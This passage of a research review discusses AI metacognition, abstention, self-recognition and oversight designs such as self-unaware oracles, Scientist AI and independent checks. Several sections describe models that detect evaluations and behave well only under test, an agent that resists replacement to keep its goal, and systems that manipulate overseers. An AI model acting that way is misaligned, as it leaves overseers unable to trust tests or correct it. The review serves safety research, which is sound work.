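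In all these comparisons, training raised or lowered abstention while the architecture stayed the same. This strongly supports the view that developers can influence abstention, though it doesn't show how good models can become at it. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training reasoning models on uncertain cases as well. They also improved abstention with a prompt that described when not to answer, but they doubt that prompting would fix the underlying weakness.

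Herd describes a more direct attempt to train self-checking. *Double-Checker* (Liu et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often repeated an error when asked to review their work. They improved greatly on difficult mathematics problems after modest training on critiques, combined with rounds of revision. Metacognition seems to improve with practice in people too. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) explains that deliberate strategies gradually become automatic routines, and argues that developers must engineer metacognition into AI explicitly because AI does not have it by nature. This is an argument against relying on scale alone to produce metacognition, but it allows for developing it through training.

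### Signals that go unused

A scoring rule that punishes wrong answers can help only if the model has some estimate of its chance of being right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such an estimate inside six open reasoning models. They split each chain of reasoning into pieces that ended in a provisional answer, and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each piece. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from this activity whether the answer was right.

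A probe's average gap between confidence and success rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 on problems similar to those in its training. A model that gives 80% confidence and gets 62 out of 100 answers right would score 0.18. For one model with eight billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic problems. Signs of success or failure appeared well before the model wrote its provisional answer.

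The models made poor use of this information and often kept checking answers that the probe rated as very likely right. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the eight-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe's confidence passed 90%, the model generated 19% less text and kept its accuracy of 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it generated 24% less text and its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a more worrying gap, in which reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but did not say so. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that models wrote doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

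An unused signal favours the training view over the view that new architectures are needed, because it means the existing network already computes part of what self-monitoring requires. A probe could not recover the network's chance of being right if the network never computed anything related to it. Many of the probes that Zhang and colleagues trained were linear, meaning that they multiplied the numbers in the network's final layer by fixed weights and added the results. A language model's output stage chooses the next word from that same layer in much the same way. In principle, then, training could connect a low chance of success to words such as "I should check this" without adding a new component.

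Training may also have strengthened the signal itself. Zhang and colleagues found that their probe performed much worse on an ordinary version of Llama than on a reasoning model with the same architecture.

But a probe learns from an answer key that researchers supply. Its success shows that the model's activity contains useful information, which may partly reflect how easy a problem looks. It does not show that the model treats this information as a judgment of its own work. Probes also transfer poorly between topics, as Herd noted. One trained on simple mathematics problems had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic problems, close to guessing. Training a model to act on the signal in mathematics might therefore do little for payment code.

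Written reasoning is another place to look for abilities that models have but do not use well. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), the think-aloud study on which Herd relied, defines 28 elements of reasoning, including self-awareness, choosing a strategy and checking a result. The researchers looked for these elements in about 192,000 records of model reasoning and 1,346 records of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that the models also attempted.

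The models displayed nearly every element at some point, but differed from people in when they used them. On problems without a clear goal or a checkable answer, their reasoning contained less self-monitoring than people's. They also tended to start building a solution before working out what the problem involved. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they knew and didn't know. The models' wrong reasoning stayed highly coherent, which makes their mistakes harder for an overseer to spot. These records contain only what people said and models wrote, so either may have monitored themselves more than their words show.

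Li and colleagues then told models to follow the order of steps that successful reasoning had taken on each type of problem. For a dilemma, this meant identifying the conflicting values, listing ways to resolve the conflict, and working out where each would lead. The strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas, without any further training. Weaker models became less accurate. The strongest models evidently had abilities they were not using, and models seem to need a certain level of capability to benefit from advice about strategy. But the researchers had chosen the strategy, so the experiment did not show that even the strongest models could choose it themselves.

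A survey of 1,598 papers on model reasoning found that few target self-awareness, while 46% study sequential reasoning. If developers have similar priorities, models may be weak at self-monitoring partly because developers have rarely tried to train it.

### A gap in training or a limit of architecture

Self-recognition could be a harder case than judging whether an answer is right. Bai and colleagues suggest that a stable sense of having written something may require persistent memory or an introspective mechanism that current language models lack. Without either, a model that recognises its habits in code it wrote last week is only inferring authorship from style.

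The suggestion that the models' architecture limits self-recognition is only a hypothesis. Bai and colleagues say that training could also explain the failures they observed, and that they could not directly test either explanation. When they told each model which ten systems might have written a text, its performance barely improved. This shows only that a better prompt was not enough, though they read it as a sign of architectural limits. They also acknowledge that companies may have trained their models to suppress self-recognition so that the models would not seem conscious.

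Many proposed remedies for weak self-recognition are changes in training. Developers could train a model on pairs of texts, one its own and one from another model, and on data that records where each text came from. They could also use statements about the model's identity and questions about its name, version, limits and role. One proposal combines training with a small change in architecture, a classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict which model produced it.

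*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a more ambitious case for architectural limits. It argues that an AI system that improves itself indefinitely without outside help would need access to an adequate description of its own workings, including its parameters if it is a bare language model. It names three possible obstacles: models have incomplete access to themselves, information flows through their layers in one direction, and they can do only a limited amount of computation at each step. A model that writes out its reasoning partly gets around the last two, because it reads its earlier words back in.

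Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present their claim that current models fall short as an assessment of the models' architecture, and they do not derive it from their mathematics alone. Their requirement is also much stricter than what the payment agent needs, because the agent can catch the double charge without a description of its own parameters.

Developers could test whether a missing ability reflects a lack of training or a limit of the architecture by keeping the architecture fixed and rewarding the ability directly. For error detection, they would train a model to flag its likely mistakes in some subjects and test it in others. For self-recognition, they would use texts of equal quality on new topics, so that the model could not rely on quality to identify its own writing. A large improvement that carried over to the new material would show that the architecture was sufficient for that ability.

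A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the training data or rewards might have been poor. The evidence for an architectural limit would be stronger if performance stopped improving despite more data, better rewards and larger models, and a design with persistent memory then did much better after the same training. Researchers could also probe the network for the relevant information. If the information was there but the model didn't use it even when rewarded for doing so, the problem would be in using the information to control behavior. If a range of probes found nothing, the network was probably not computing the information.

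The results so far suggest that models' trouble noticing errors comes from a gap in training, because models with the same architecture behave differently after different training and contain signals they hardly use. The tests by Bai and colleagues don't settle whether the same is true of self-recognition.

### Safe without a self-model

If ordinary safety training were enough by itself, developers could build a safe system without first settling these questions about self-monitoring and self-recognition. The argument is that harm comes from what a system does, and training can shape that directly. For example, a developer could train the payment agent to attach a unique identifier to every charge, so that the card company can ignore a repeated request. The agent would then avoid charging anyone twice without noticing a mistake, doubting itself or knowing what kind of system it is. Similarly,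 a system can learn to send users regular updates without knowing that it belongs to a group of systems that should send them.

This approach also avoids relying on a confidence signal that may be wrong, and developers can test the agent's behaviour directly. But it has difficulty with situations that the training did not cover. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 9,900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. If it causes harm in one out of every 1,000 familiar cases and one out of every five unfamiliar ones, the familiar changes cause about 10 harmful incidents and the unfamiliar ones about 20. Even if training eliminated harm in familiar cases, about 20 incidents a year would remain.

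If a system failed in 20 of 100 unfamiliar cases, self-monitoring that caught half of those failures would prevent 10 incidents. Broader training that made 90 of the 100 cases familiar would prevent about 18, without any self-monitoring. These numbers are invented, and the comparison could easily go the other way, depending on how quickly new kinds of situation appear and how many of them developers can anticipate. Broad training may well be enough for a narrow job with stable rules, but it is much less likely to be enough for a system that takes on new kinds of work every week.

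Later training can also undo earlier caution, as happened to Tülu 3's abstention when the model was rewarded for correct answers. Developers who rely on trained behaviour would have to retest it after every substantial change to the model.

Researchers could test the claim directly by giving two copies of a model the same safety training, improving self-monitoring in only one, and counting harmful actions on tasks unlike any in the training. If both copies took harmful actions equally often across many such tasks, self-monitoring would be adding little to safety on those tasks. Scores for calibration, delegation and abstention cannot replace this experiment, because a model may be badly calibrated but harmless thanks to good trained habits, or may be well calibrated and still knowingly do harm.

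## The case for AI with little self-awareness, checked from outside

Some researchers think a system becomes more dangerous as it learns what it is, so they deny that safe AI needs self-monitoring and would keep its self-awareness low. Others don't mind how much a system knows about itself, as long as something independent of the system checks it. The two views often go together, since a system that knows little about itself needs something else to check it, but a person can hold either without the other.

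### What a system could do with self-knowledge

A system that knows it exists and can affect the world may pursue interests of its own, such as staying switched on. If it also knows its circumstances, it may be able to tell a test from real use and behave well only during tests.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the danger of self-interest to memory. To pursue a goal, a system has to keep it in some persistent internal state. That state can also store facts about the system and its surroundings, giving the system situational awareness. Almost any lasting goal then becomes a reason to keep running. If the payment agent had a lasting goal of reducing failed charges and learned that the company would replace it on Friday, staying in service would help it reach that goal, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake.

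OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models adjusted their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, and mentions evidence that some may be able to detect training too.

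To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the payment agent takes a harmful shortcut in 10% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will see the shortcut in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognises 20.6%, they will see it in 7.9%, which is still a clear warning. If it recognises 95%, they will see it in only 0.5%. Testers could correct for this if they knew how often the agent recognised a test, but they usually have to rely on a model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

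A rise in evaluation awareness is not by itself evidence of deception, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it always does. Recognising a test may also take little self-knowledge, since a made-up company with a conveniently placed password file looks like a test to anyone who has read about AI tests.

### A world-model with no "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he described as preliminary brainstorming, Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, with no self-knowledge. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of data, perhaps everything on the internet, and would build a model of the world in the process. Nothing in that model would be marked as "this is me" or "I did this". If the system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that computer, but it would not conclude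 that it was the project.

People would have to question such a system indirectly. To look for a cure for cancer, they could program it to find the most probable scenario in which scientists somewhere discover one within ten years. They would then test the treatment themselves.

Byrnes argues that to manipulate someone deliberately, a system has to connect its own action to that person's response, as in "if I write this answer, the engineer will approve the change". He would therefore remove the system's knowledge of its own actions. Even if the system understood engineers perfectly, it could not choose an answer for its effect on them, because it would not know that it gave answers. For the same reason, it could not plan to keep itself running.

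The system could still leave out something vital. If people asked for a scenario that ends cancer, it might describe a plague that kills everyone, or a drug whose lethal side effect it treated as irrelevant. Byrnes would ask follow-up questions about a treatment's effects and how it works. He expects the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative.

Byrnes thinks the design is incompatible with reinforcement learning, because a system rewarded for the results of its actions has to represent those actions. He also expects that an agent built this way would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting to that model, with unpredictable results. His argument therefore applies to a system that answers questions, but is of little use to a company that wants an agent to write and merge code.

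### Would a capable learner discover itself?

The main objection to Byrnes's proposal came from a reader who agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knows how to build one. Training keeps whatever improves prediction, and a system whose answers affect the world can predict the world better if it knows that they do. For example, if the oracle's cancer cure made the news and changed medical research, a version that recognised its own influence might forecast the next year's research more accurately. On this view, a sufficiently general learner will work out that it exists, even if its designers don't want it to.

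Byrnes conceded part of this. His clear example of a self-unaware system had been an idealised learning procedure that searches every computable way of predicting the data, but he later accepted that the predictor it selects might have a self-concept. He still thought designers could withhold the facts from which a system would learn about itself, such as what it is calculating now or what it has just written to memory. Without those facts, the system could read many stories about an oracle in Mexico but would have no knowledge of itself to connect them to.

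Removing every trace of the system from its data would be harder. Another reader had worked for a company that anonymised its customer data to the legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data was a poor option and preferred to block the system's access to its own workings, which he compared to a computer security problem. This task is more definite, but his proposal does not include a tested way to do it.

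John Maxwell (2021), in *Predictions & Self-awareness*, supports Byrnes with an analogy. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror matches what it sees with a sense of self that evolution gave it. Training a predictor on data about itself is like showing it a mirror, but without a built-in sense of self, it has nothing to match that data with. Maxwell therefore considers the risk of self-awareness low, though he adds that purely predictive systems may not be completely safe.

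Maxwell and Byrnes had disagreed earlier about how far a system's self-knowledge would spread, in an exchange over Maxwell's posts on the "predict-o-matic", an imagined machine that only makes predictions. Maxwell knew of no learning algorithm that had begun to introspect spontaneously, and thought a system might become good at prediction without introspecting. Byrnes argued that a capable system with any concept of itself as an actor would extend that concept by noticing that its own processes resemble human thought. He compared this to seeing that the same law governs apples and planets. He thought the only reliable way to prevent it was to leave out the concept of self from the start. Maxwell expected most ways of doing that to be brittle, and suspected that the real danger came from a system being an agent. Byrnes claimed only that self-unaware systems are comparatively safe, which leaves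 open whether self-aware ones must be dangerous.

Tests of language models provide some evidence on this dispute. Ackerman (2025), who also devised the Delegate Game, proposes a red line against self-aware AI in a course project. The project also describes tests of whether models can identify things like their name, their abilities and their own writing. Models trained on human feedback did better than others at most of these tasks, which suggests that some of their self-knowledge comes from training that developers could avoid. But the other models were also trained on a lot of text about AI. A fairer test would leave out both human feedback and text about AI, make the model as capable as possible, and check whether it began to treat any system in its data as itself.

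Even an AI with no self-knowledge might not be safe. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that evolution has no self-awareness, yet it produces creatures that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Something similar could happen if companies shut down oracles whose answers made them seem useless and kept the ones whose answers encouraged further use. Byrnes replied that such a process can only repeat what has already happened to work, and that it is much easier to control than planning. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) raises a related problem. If developers judge an oracle by its accuracy, it has an incentive to give answers that make events easier to predict. Developers therefore have to consider what they reward as well as what the system knows.

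### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators try to address both problems in a design called Scientist AI. In the 2025 version, one part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can act only by giving probabilities. It also starts afresh with each question, so it has no memory in which to store a goal or build up a picture of its situation.

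A hidden goal might still work out its situation from the wording of a question. To prevent this, people could leave the AI out of the question, or tell it to assume that its answer will have no effect. The definition of conditional probability limits how far they can take this. The probability of an answer $y$, given a question and its assumptions $x$, is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)}$$

If the assumptions contradict what the system has learned, $P(x)$ and $P(x,y)$ are both zero. The fraction is then undefined, and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden goal could determine which answer the system gives without reducing its accuracy. Pretending that the AI does not exist is therefore safe only when this is consistent with everything else the system believes.

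The version from July 2026 allows the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. This is useful because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the predictor publishes a low estimate of the risk, but a 95% chance if it publishes a high one, because savers would then rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate. In the new design, separate software chooses between such forecasts using rules that people have written and can inspect.

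The predictor is supposed to be safe because it has no preference about which forecast comes true. Bengio and colleagues would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happens after it gives an answer. They would also record most text as a claim someone made, so that the predictor learns to explain why people express goals without adopting those goals.

They then give a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

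$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A dangerous predictor here is one likely to cause a specified serious harm even with a separate check that blocks answers that look too risky. If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If the share is one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

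Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality under stated assumptions, but their reasons for expecting both numbers to be small are less formal. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance and which training would not reward. They exclude misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. They give requirements for the software that would label the data, but no finished algorithm.

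The 2026 design seems to depend less than the 2025 design on keeping the system ignorant. If the newer design worked, a system could understand that its answers change the world and still have no interest in how they change it. That would support Maxwell's suspicion that self-awareness matters less than agency.

### Self-awareness as a red line

Ackerman would treat self-aware AI as a red line that developers should not cross. He defines self-awareness as recognising oneself as an individual, separate from others and continuous over time. It includes knowing one's own knowledge, abilities, preferences and goals, and having a lasting record of them that makes it possible to maintain and pursue them. He distinguishes self-awareness from consciousness, but notes that an outside observer cannot tell the two apart.

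The lasting record links his proposal to the concern about memory in the 2025 version of Scientist AI. But the definition also covers a system's knowledge of what it knows, which an overseer would usually want it to have. Banning everything in the definition could rule out a model that accurately reports a 62% chance of being right. A ban on lasting goals and interests would target the danger more closely.

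Enforcement would also be difficult. The World Economic Forum (2025) discusses possible red lines for behaviour, such as a ban on AI systems copying themselves autonomously. One clear incident would show that a system had broken that rule. Self-awareness, however, comes in degrees, and Ackerman's own experiments found weak abilities that varied between tasks. Regulators would therefore have to decide which tests counted and what score was too high. They could not go by how self-aware a system sounded in conversation. Ackerman cites a 2023 survey in which 19% of the American public believed that AI was already sentient.

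### Checks that don't depend on the system

People who care mainly about independence can avoid most of these questions. They think whoever vouches for a piece of work should not have done it or share the weaknesses of whoever did. For example, a company's managers prepare its accounts, but an outside auditor compares them with evidence from other sources, such as balances the bank confirms directly. The auditor doesn't have to know whether the managers are honest or aware of their own mistakes. But independence can fail in practice. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and did not stop the accounting fraud that came to light in 2001.

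Independent checks matter even when the part being checked has no motive to deceive. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. Faulty readings triggered the software before crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The sensor had no interests or self-model, but the system still needed a second source of information that would not fail in the same way at the same time.

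The company could check the payment agent's work by simulating a timed-out charge and by comparing the card network's records with customers' orders. Neither check requires the agent to recognise its code or doubt its work. A provenance record could show which system made the change. A fresh session of the same model would be a less independent check, since it might have the same blind spots and favour its own output.

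Overseers can't entirely ignore an agent's self-knowledge, because an agent with evaluation awareness can tell it is being tested and may behave differently. What the agent can work out about its situation matters more when a check relies more on its behaviour during the test. The company can use a simulated charge to see what the agent's code does, regardless of what the agent knew when it wrote the code. But a simulated workday, in which testers watch what the agent chooses to do, is informative only if the agent would make the same choices in real use.

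Outside checks also need access, time and competence. An auditor who cannot see the bank's records has to trust the managers, and an AI evaluator may need logs, training data or a view of the model's internal activity, which a developer may want to keep secret. Suppose the payment agent makes 50 changes a day and an engineer needs an hour to review each one. Reviewing them all would occupy more than six engineers. Reviewing a random tenth would take five hours a day but miss about nine out of ten faults.

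Competent checkers become harder to find as AI systems improve. Bengio and colleagues would require an AI that checks another AI to be at least as capable as the system it checks. This is expensive, and someone must also establish that the checker is trustworthy. Some checks need only an ordinary program, which can find two charges for one order however sophisticated the code that caused them. But people have to think of such a check in advance, and they are least likely to have done so for a new kind of fault. Self-monitoring could reduce the work of outside review by directing engineers to the changes most likely to be wrong, provided that it doesn't bring the dangers of self-awareness.

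### Self-monitoring without self-recognition

The function $c(q,a)$ is a system's estimate of the probability that answer $a$ to question $q$ is correct. Its inputs don't include who wrote the answer. The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained already work somewhat like this, since they contain no concept of authorship.

Developers can turn the estimate into self-monitoring by applying it to each of the system's drafts and holding back the doubtful ones. The check applies to the system's own work because of how the developers connected the parts, just as a smoke alarm monitors a particular kitchen without any information about which kitchen it is in.

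Scientist AI includes a version of this. Bengio and colleagues want it to learn how reliable its own outputs are, and to give an error range for a probability when it has not had enough computation to be precise. Suppose a company allows only actions with less than a 1% chance of harm, and the system estimates 0.6% with a range from 0.2% to 1.5%. A cautious rule would block the action because the true probability could exceed 1%. The system supplies the estimate and the range, and separate software acts on them.

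Psychology offers limited support for separating metacognition from self-awareness. In their review of AI awareness, Li and colleagues treat the two as related but distinct, and cite brain-imaging studies that link them to partly different regions. But they also describe self-awareness as a source of information that metacognition needs, and findings about human brains may not apply to machines.

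A system that ignores who wrote an answer loses some useful evidence. For example, an answer about tax law may look 80% likely to be right when the model that wrote it gets only 62% of such questions right. But the system can use that track record as a fact about whichever model wrote the answer, without identifying itself as that model. It could not find last week's faulty changes by recognising them as its own, but a record of which model made each change could identify them.

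The separation is less complete in an agent. To foresee a double charge, the payment agent has to represent the retry it is about to make and its consequences, which makes it self-aware by Byrnes's definition. But it doesn't have to recognise its own code, know its name, or care whether it will be running next week. An agent could therefore have enough self-knowledge to notice a harmful action and much less than it would need to pursue its own interests, although Byrnes would expect a capable agent to develop the rest.

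The case for self-monitoring and the case for low self-awareness therefore conflict little over systems that predict, somewhat more over systems that act, and most over systems that examine their own goals. Yudkowsky's correctable system has to see itself as possibly flawed, which requires a self-model. Herd wants an agent with lasting memory to compare each new goal with its existing ones, but Scientist AI would have no lasting memory in which to keep them.

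## Can current models recognise their own output, and does this make them favour it?

Several recent models can pick their own text out of a pair much more often than chance, but most do only slightly better than chance when they see a single text and have to say whether they wrote it. If a model used as a judge can tell which of two answers is its own, it may favour that answer and give biased comparisons to the company that relies on it. Fine-tuning can improve recognition and can also make a model favour its own text more, but nobody has measured how much of the favouritism in ordinary models comes from recognition.

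### The dispute of 2024

For their 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections, one from the BBC and one from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In one task the model had to say which summary it had written, and in another which it preferred. They showed every pair in both orders because models often choose by position. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the order changed.

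GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed close to chance. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 articles from each of two collections in turn. Its average confidence in the right answer rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on the BBC articles and from 0.48 to 0.96 on the others. Its preference for its own summaries rose by similar amounts, from 0.58 to 0.90 and from 0.43 to 0.97. Llama 2 seems to have learned much less. The paper reports over 90% accuracy for both models after training, but Llama 2's average scores on the collections it trained on were only 0.45 and 0.59.

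A few months later, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no general self-recognition in ten models. Each model wrote questions, similar to a bank's security questions, whose answers should help it recognise itself. All ten models answered a sample of these questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

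When asked to identify their own answers, the weaker models consistently chose answers by stronger models, and the stronger models chose their own. The overall pattern was the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer a model preferred. The models followed the quality heuristic and claimed whichever answer seemed best. Davidson and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on human preferences, which teaches a model to produce answers people rate highly. Such a model may treat any excellent answer as something it would write.

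Some models also had obvious habits. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal. In tests with answers of up to 100 words, Opus picked out its own answer 82% of the time when the answer had a preamble, 75% when it had a refusal and 62% when it had neither. Opus may have recognised its plain answers, but it was one of the strongest models in the test, so choosing the best answer would also have led it to its own.

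Laine, Chughtai and colleagues set a harder task the same year in *Me, Myself, and AI*. As Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) describe it in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, a model read the start of a text by a person, wrote a continuation, and later had to tell its continuation from the real one. Several larger models did better than chance, but the small Llama 2 model did not. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, gave the same task to 18 models as one of 15 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50% on all 15, so it must have beaten chance at recognition. People who tried the recognition task in a pilot scored 100%.

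Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (not the Arjun Panickssery who led the work on news summaries) studied what the chat version of Llama 3 8B relies on when it recognises its own text. The model could distinguish its text from human text in all four of their collections, and from other models' text in three. However, it often wrote more than the other models and was using length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, it lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other chat models, though it could still distinguish its writing from people's.

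A model that recognises its own text by length may still be using self-knowledge, because a tendency to write long answers is a fact about the model, as Ackerman and Panickssery point out. The base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, also detected differences in length but drew the wrong conclusion from them, and it failed to recognise its own text. The chat version probably learned what its own answers look like during chat training. But this knowledge is crude, and it helps little when the other author is a chat model that writes at the same length.

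### Ten models and 2,000 texts

Bai and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute in October 2025 with ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on 20 everyday subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Each model then judged all 2,000 texts, once in the yes/no task and once in the ten-way task.

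On the yes/no task, average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, even though longer texts contain more clues about style. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%, and no model did better than that.

The models failed in opposite ways. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text as their own. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" in its written reasoning because claiming authorship without certainty would be a bad idea. GLM claimed nearly half of the texts. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, so the model with that score must have claimed at least 786 of the 900 texts that others wrote. That model must have been Gemini, since no other model answered "yes" to most of the long texts.

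The models were 10 to 11% accurate on the ten-way task, compared with 10% for random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses about short texts and 97.7% of their guesses about long ones, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all of its own texts without distinguishing them from other models' texts.

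Some of the reasoning behind these guesses sounded expert. For example, GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a phrase of the form "not merely X but Y". But the text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the test.

### What the accuracy figures hide

Bai and colleagues conclude that current models consistently fail at self-recognition. Their ten-way results support this for naming a text's author, but their yes/no results are harder to interpret because yes/no accuracy depends both on how well a model tells its own text from others' and on how willing it is to claim any text as its own.

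Suppose a model judges 1,000 texts, 100 of which are its own. It claims 60 of its own texts and 90 of the other 900. It is right about 60 texts that it wrote and 810 that it did not, so its accuracy is 87%, below the 90% it would get by always answering "no". Yet it claims 60% of its own texts and only 10% of everyone else's, which is clear evidence of recognition. Balanced accuracy reveals this by giving the two groups of texts equal weight:

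$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{60}{100}+\frac{810}{900}\right)=0.75$$

A model that always answers "no" scores 0.5 on this measure, and one that answers at random averages 0.5 too.

Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of a model's claimed texts that it really wrote, and recall is the share of its own texts that it claims. The model in the example has a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%, which gives an F1 of 0.48. If a model claims a random share $q$ of all the texts, its expected precision is 0.1 and its expected recall is $q$, so its F1 will be about

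$$F_1\approx\frac{2\times 0.1\times q}{0.1+q}$$

The expected F1 score from guessing is 0.10 if the model labels a tenth of the texts as its own, 0.17 if it labels half and 0.18 if it labels all of them. The expected score from guessing is therefore at most about 0.18, but it can easily exceed the 0.10 that Bai and colleagues use as their benchmark for chance.

All ten models scored below 0.30. Bai and colleagues attribute the higher scores of GLM, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the many texts these models wrongly claimed as their own. Such false claims can fully explain a score of up to 0.18. A score between 0.18 and 0.30 would suggest some recognition, though much less than in the example.

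The models that nearly always answered "no" are even harder to assess, because a model that recognised its texts but was reluctant to claim them would give the same answers. GPT-4 behaved similarly when Panickssery and colleagues tested it in 2024. When it saw one of its own summaries, it gave an average probability of about 4% that it was the author. It did far better with pairs, where it had to choose one summary as its own and its reluctance could not affect the result.

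### How the question changes the answer

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (August 2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers pose the question. They tested 21 models from seven companies, 13 of them on every version of the test. The models answered 250 prompts, which asked them to summarise articles, hold ordinary conversations, respond to sensitive questions and write code. Each model then judged either a pair of answers or a single one. The answers appeared either inside the user's message or as if the model had given them earlier in the conversation.

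Models were usually better at recognising their own text in pairs, where they could compare two styles directly and had about twice as much text to judge from. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out their own text around 80% of the time or more in all four kinds of writing. With single texts, most models were much closer to chance. This fits the earlier disagreement fairly well, since Laine and colleagues used pairs and Bai and colleagues used single texts.

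A judge that ranks two chatbots' answers is given two texts to compare, while a coding agent that reviews one proposed change is given only one. The agent is therefore less likely to recognise its own code than the judge is to recognise its own answer, unless a log or the conversation identifies the author.

But format can't explain everything, because Davidson and colleagues also used pairs and found that models mostly relied on the quality heuristic. St. Amand and colleagues found this heuristic too. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored well below 50% on several kinds of text, so they could tell the texts apart but usually claimed the wrong one as their own.

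To separate recognition from quality, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On this kind of scale, a lead of 100 points means that people should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The gap between the ratings of the judging model and its rival explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy, after allowing for differences between judging models and kinds of text. For pairs inside the user's message, the fitted relationship was

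$$\text{accuracy}=\alpha+0.15\times\frac{\text{own rating}-\text{rival's rating}}{100}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected accuracy against a rival with the same rating, so it estimates how well a model recognises its own text when overall quality doesn't help. It averaged 0.60, so a typical model would identify its own text 75% of the time against a rival rated 100 points lower, but only 45% of the time against one rated 100 points higher.

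Some models ran both with and without written reasoning, which gave 23 set-ups with ratings. Of these, 21 had an $\alpha$ above 0.5, and for 17 the whole 95% confidence interval was above 0.5. With single texts, 19 of the 23 were above 0.5, but the average was only 0.54. When a single text appeared as the model's own earlier answer, all 12 models with ratings were within five points of chance. Individual models varied a great deal, as these estimates from St. Amand and colleagues show:

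| Model | Own text in a pair | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

All of these figures are from tests in which the text appeared inside the user's message and the rival had the same rating. The single-text figures weight a model's own texts and others' texts equally, so they avoid the problem with the 90% baseline.

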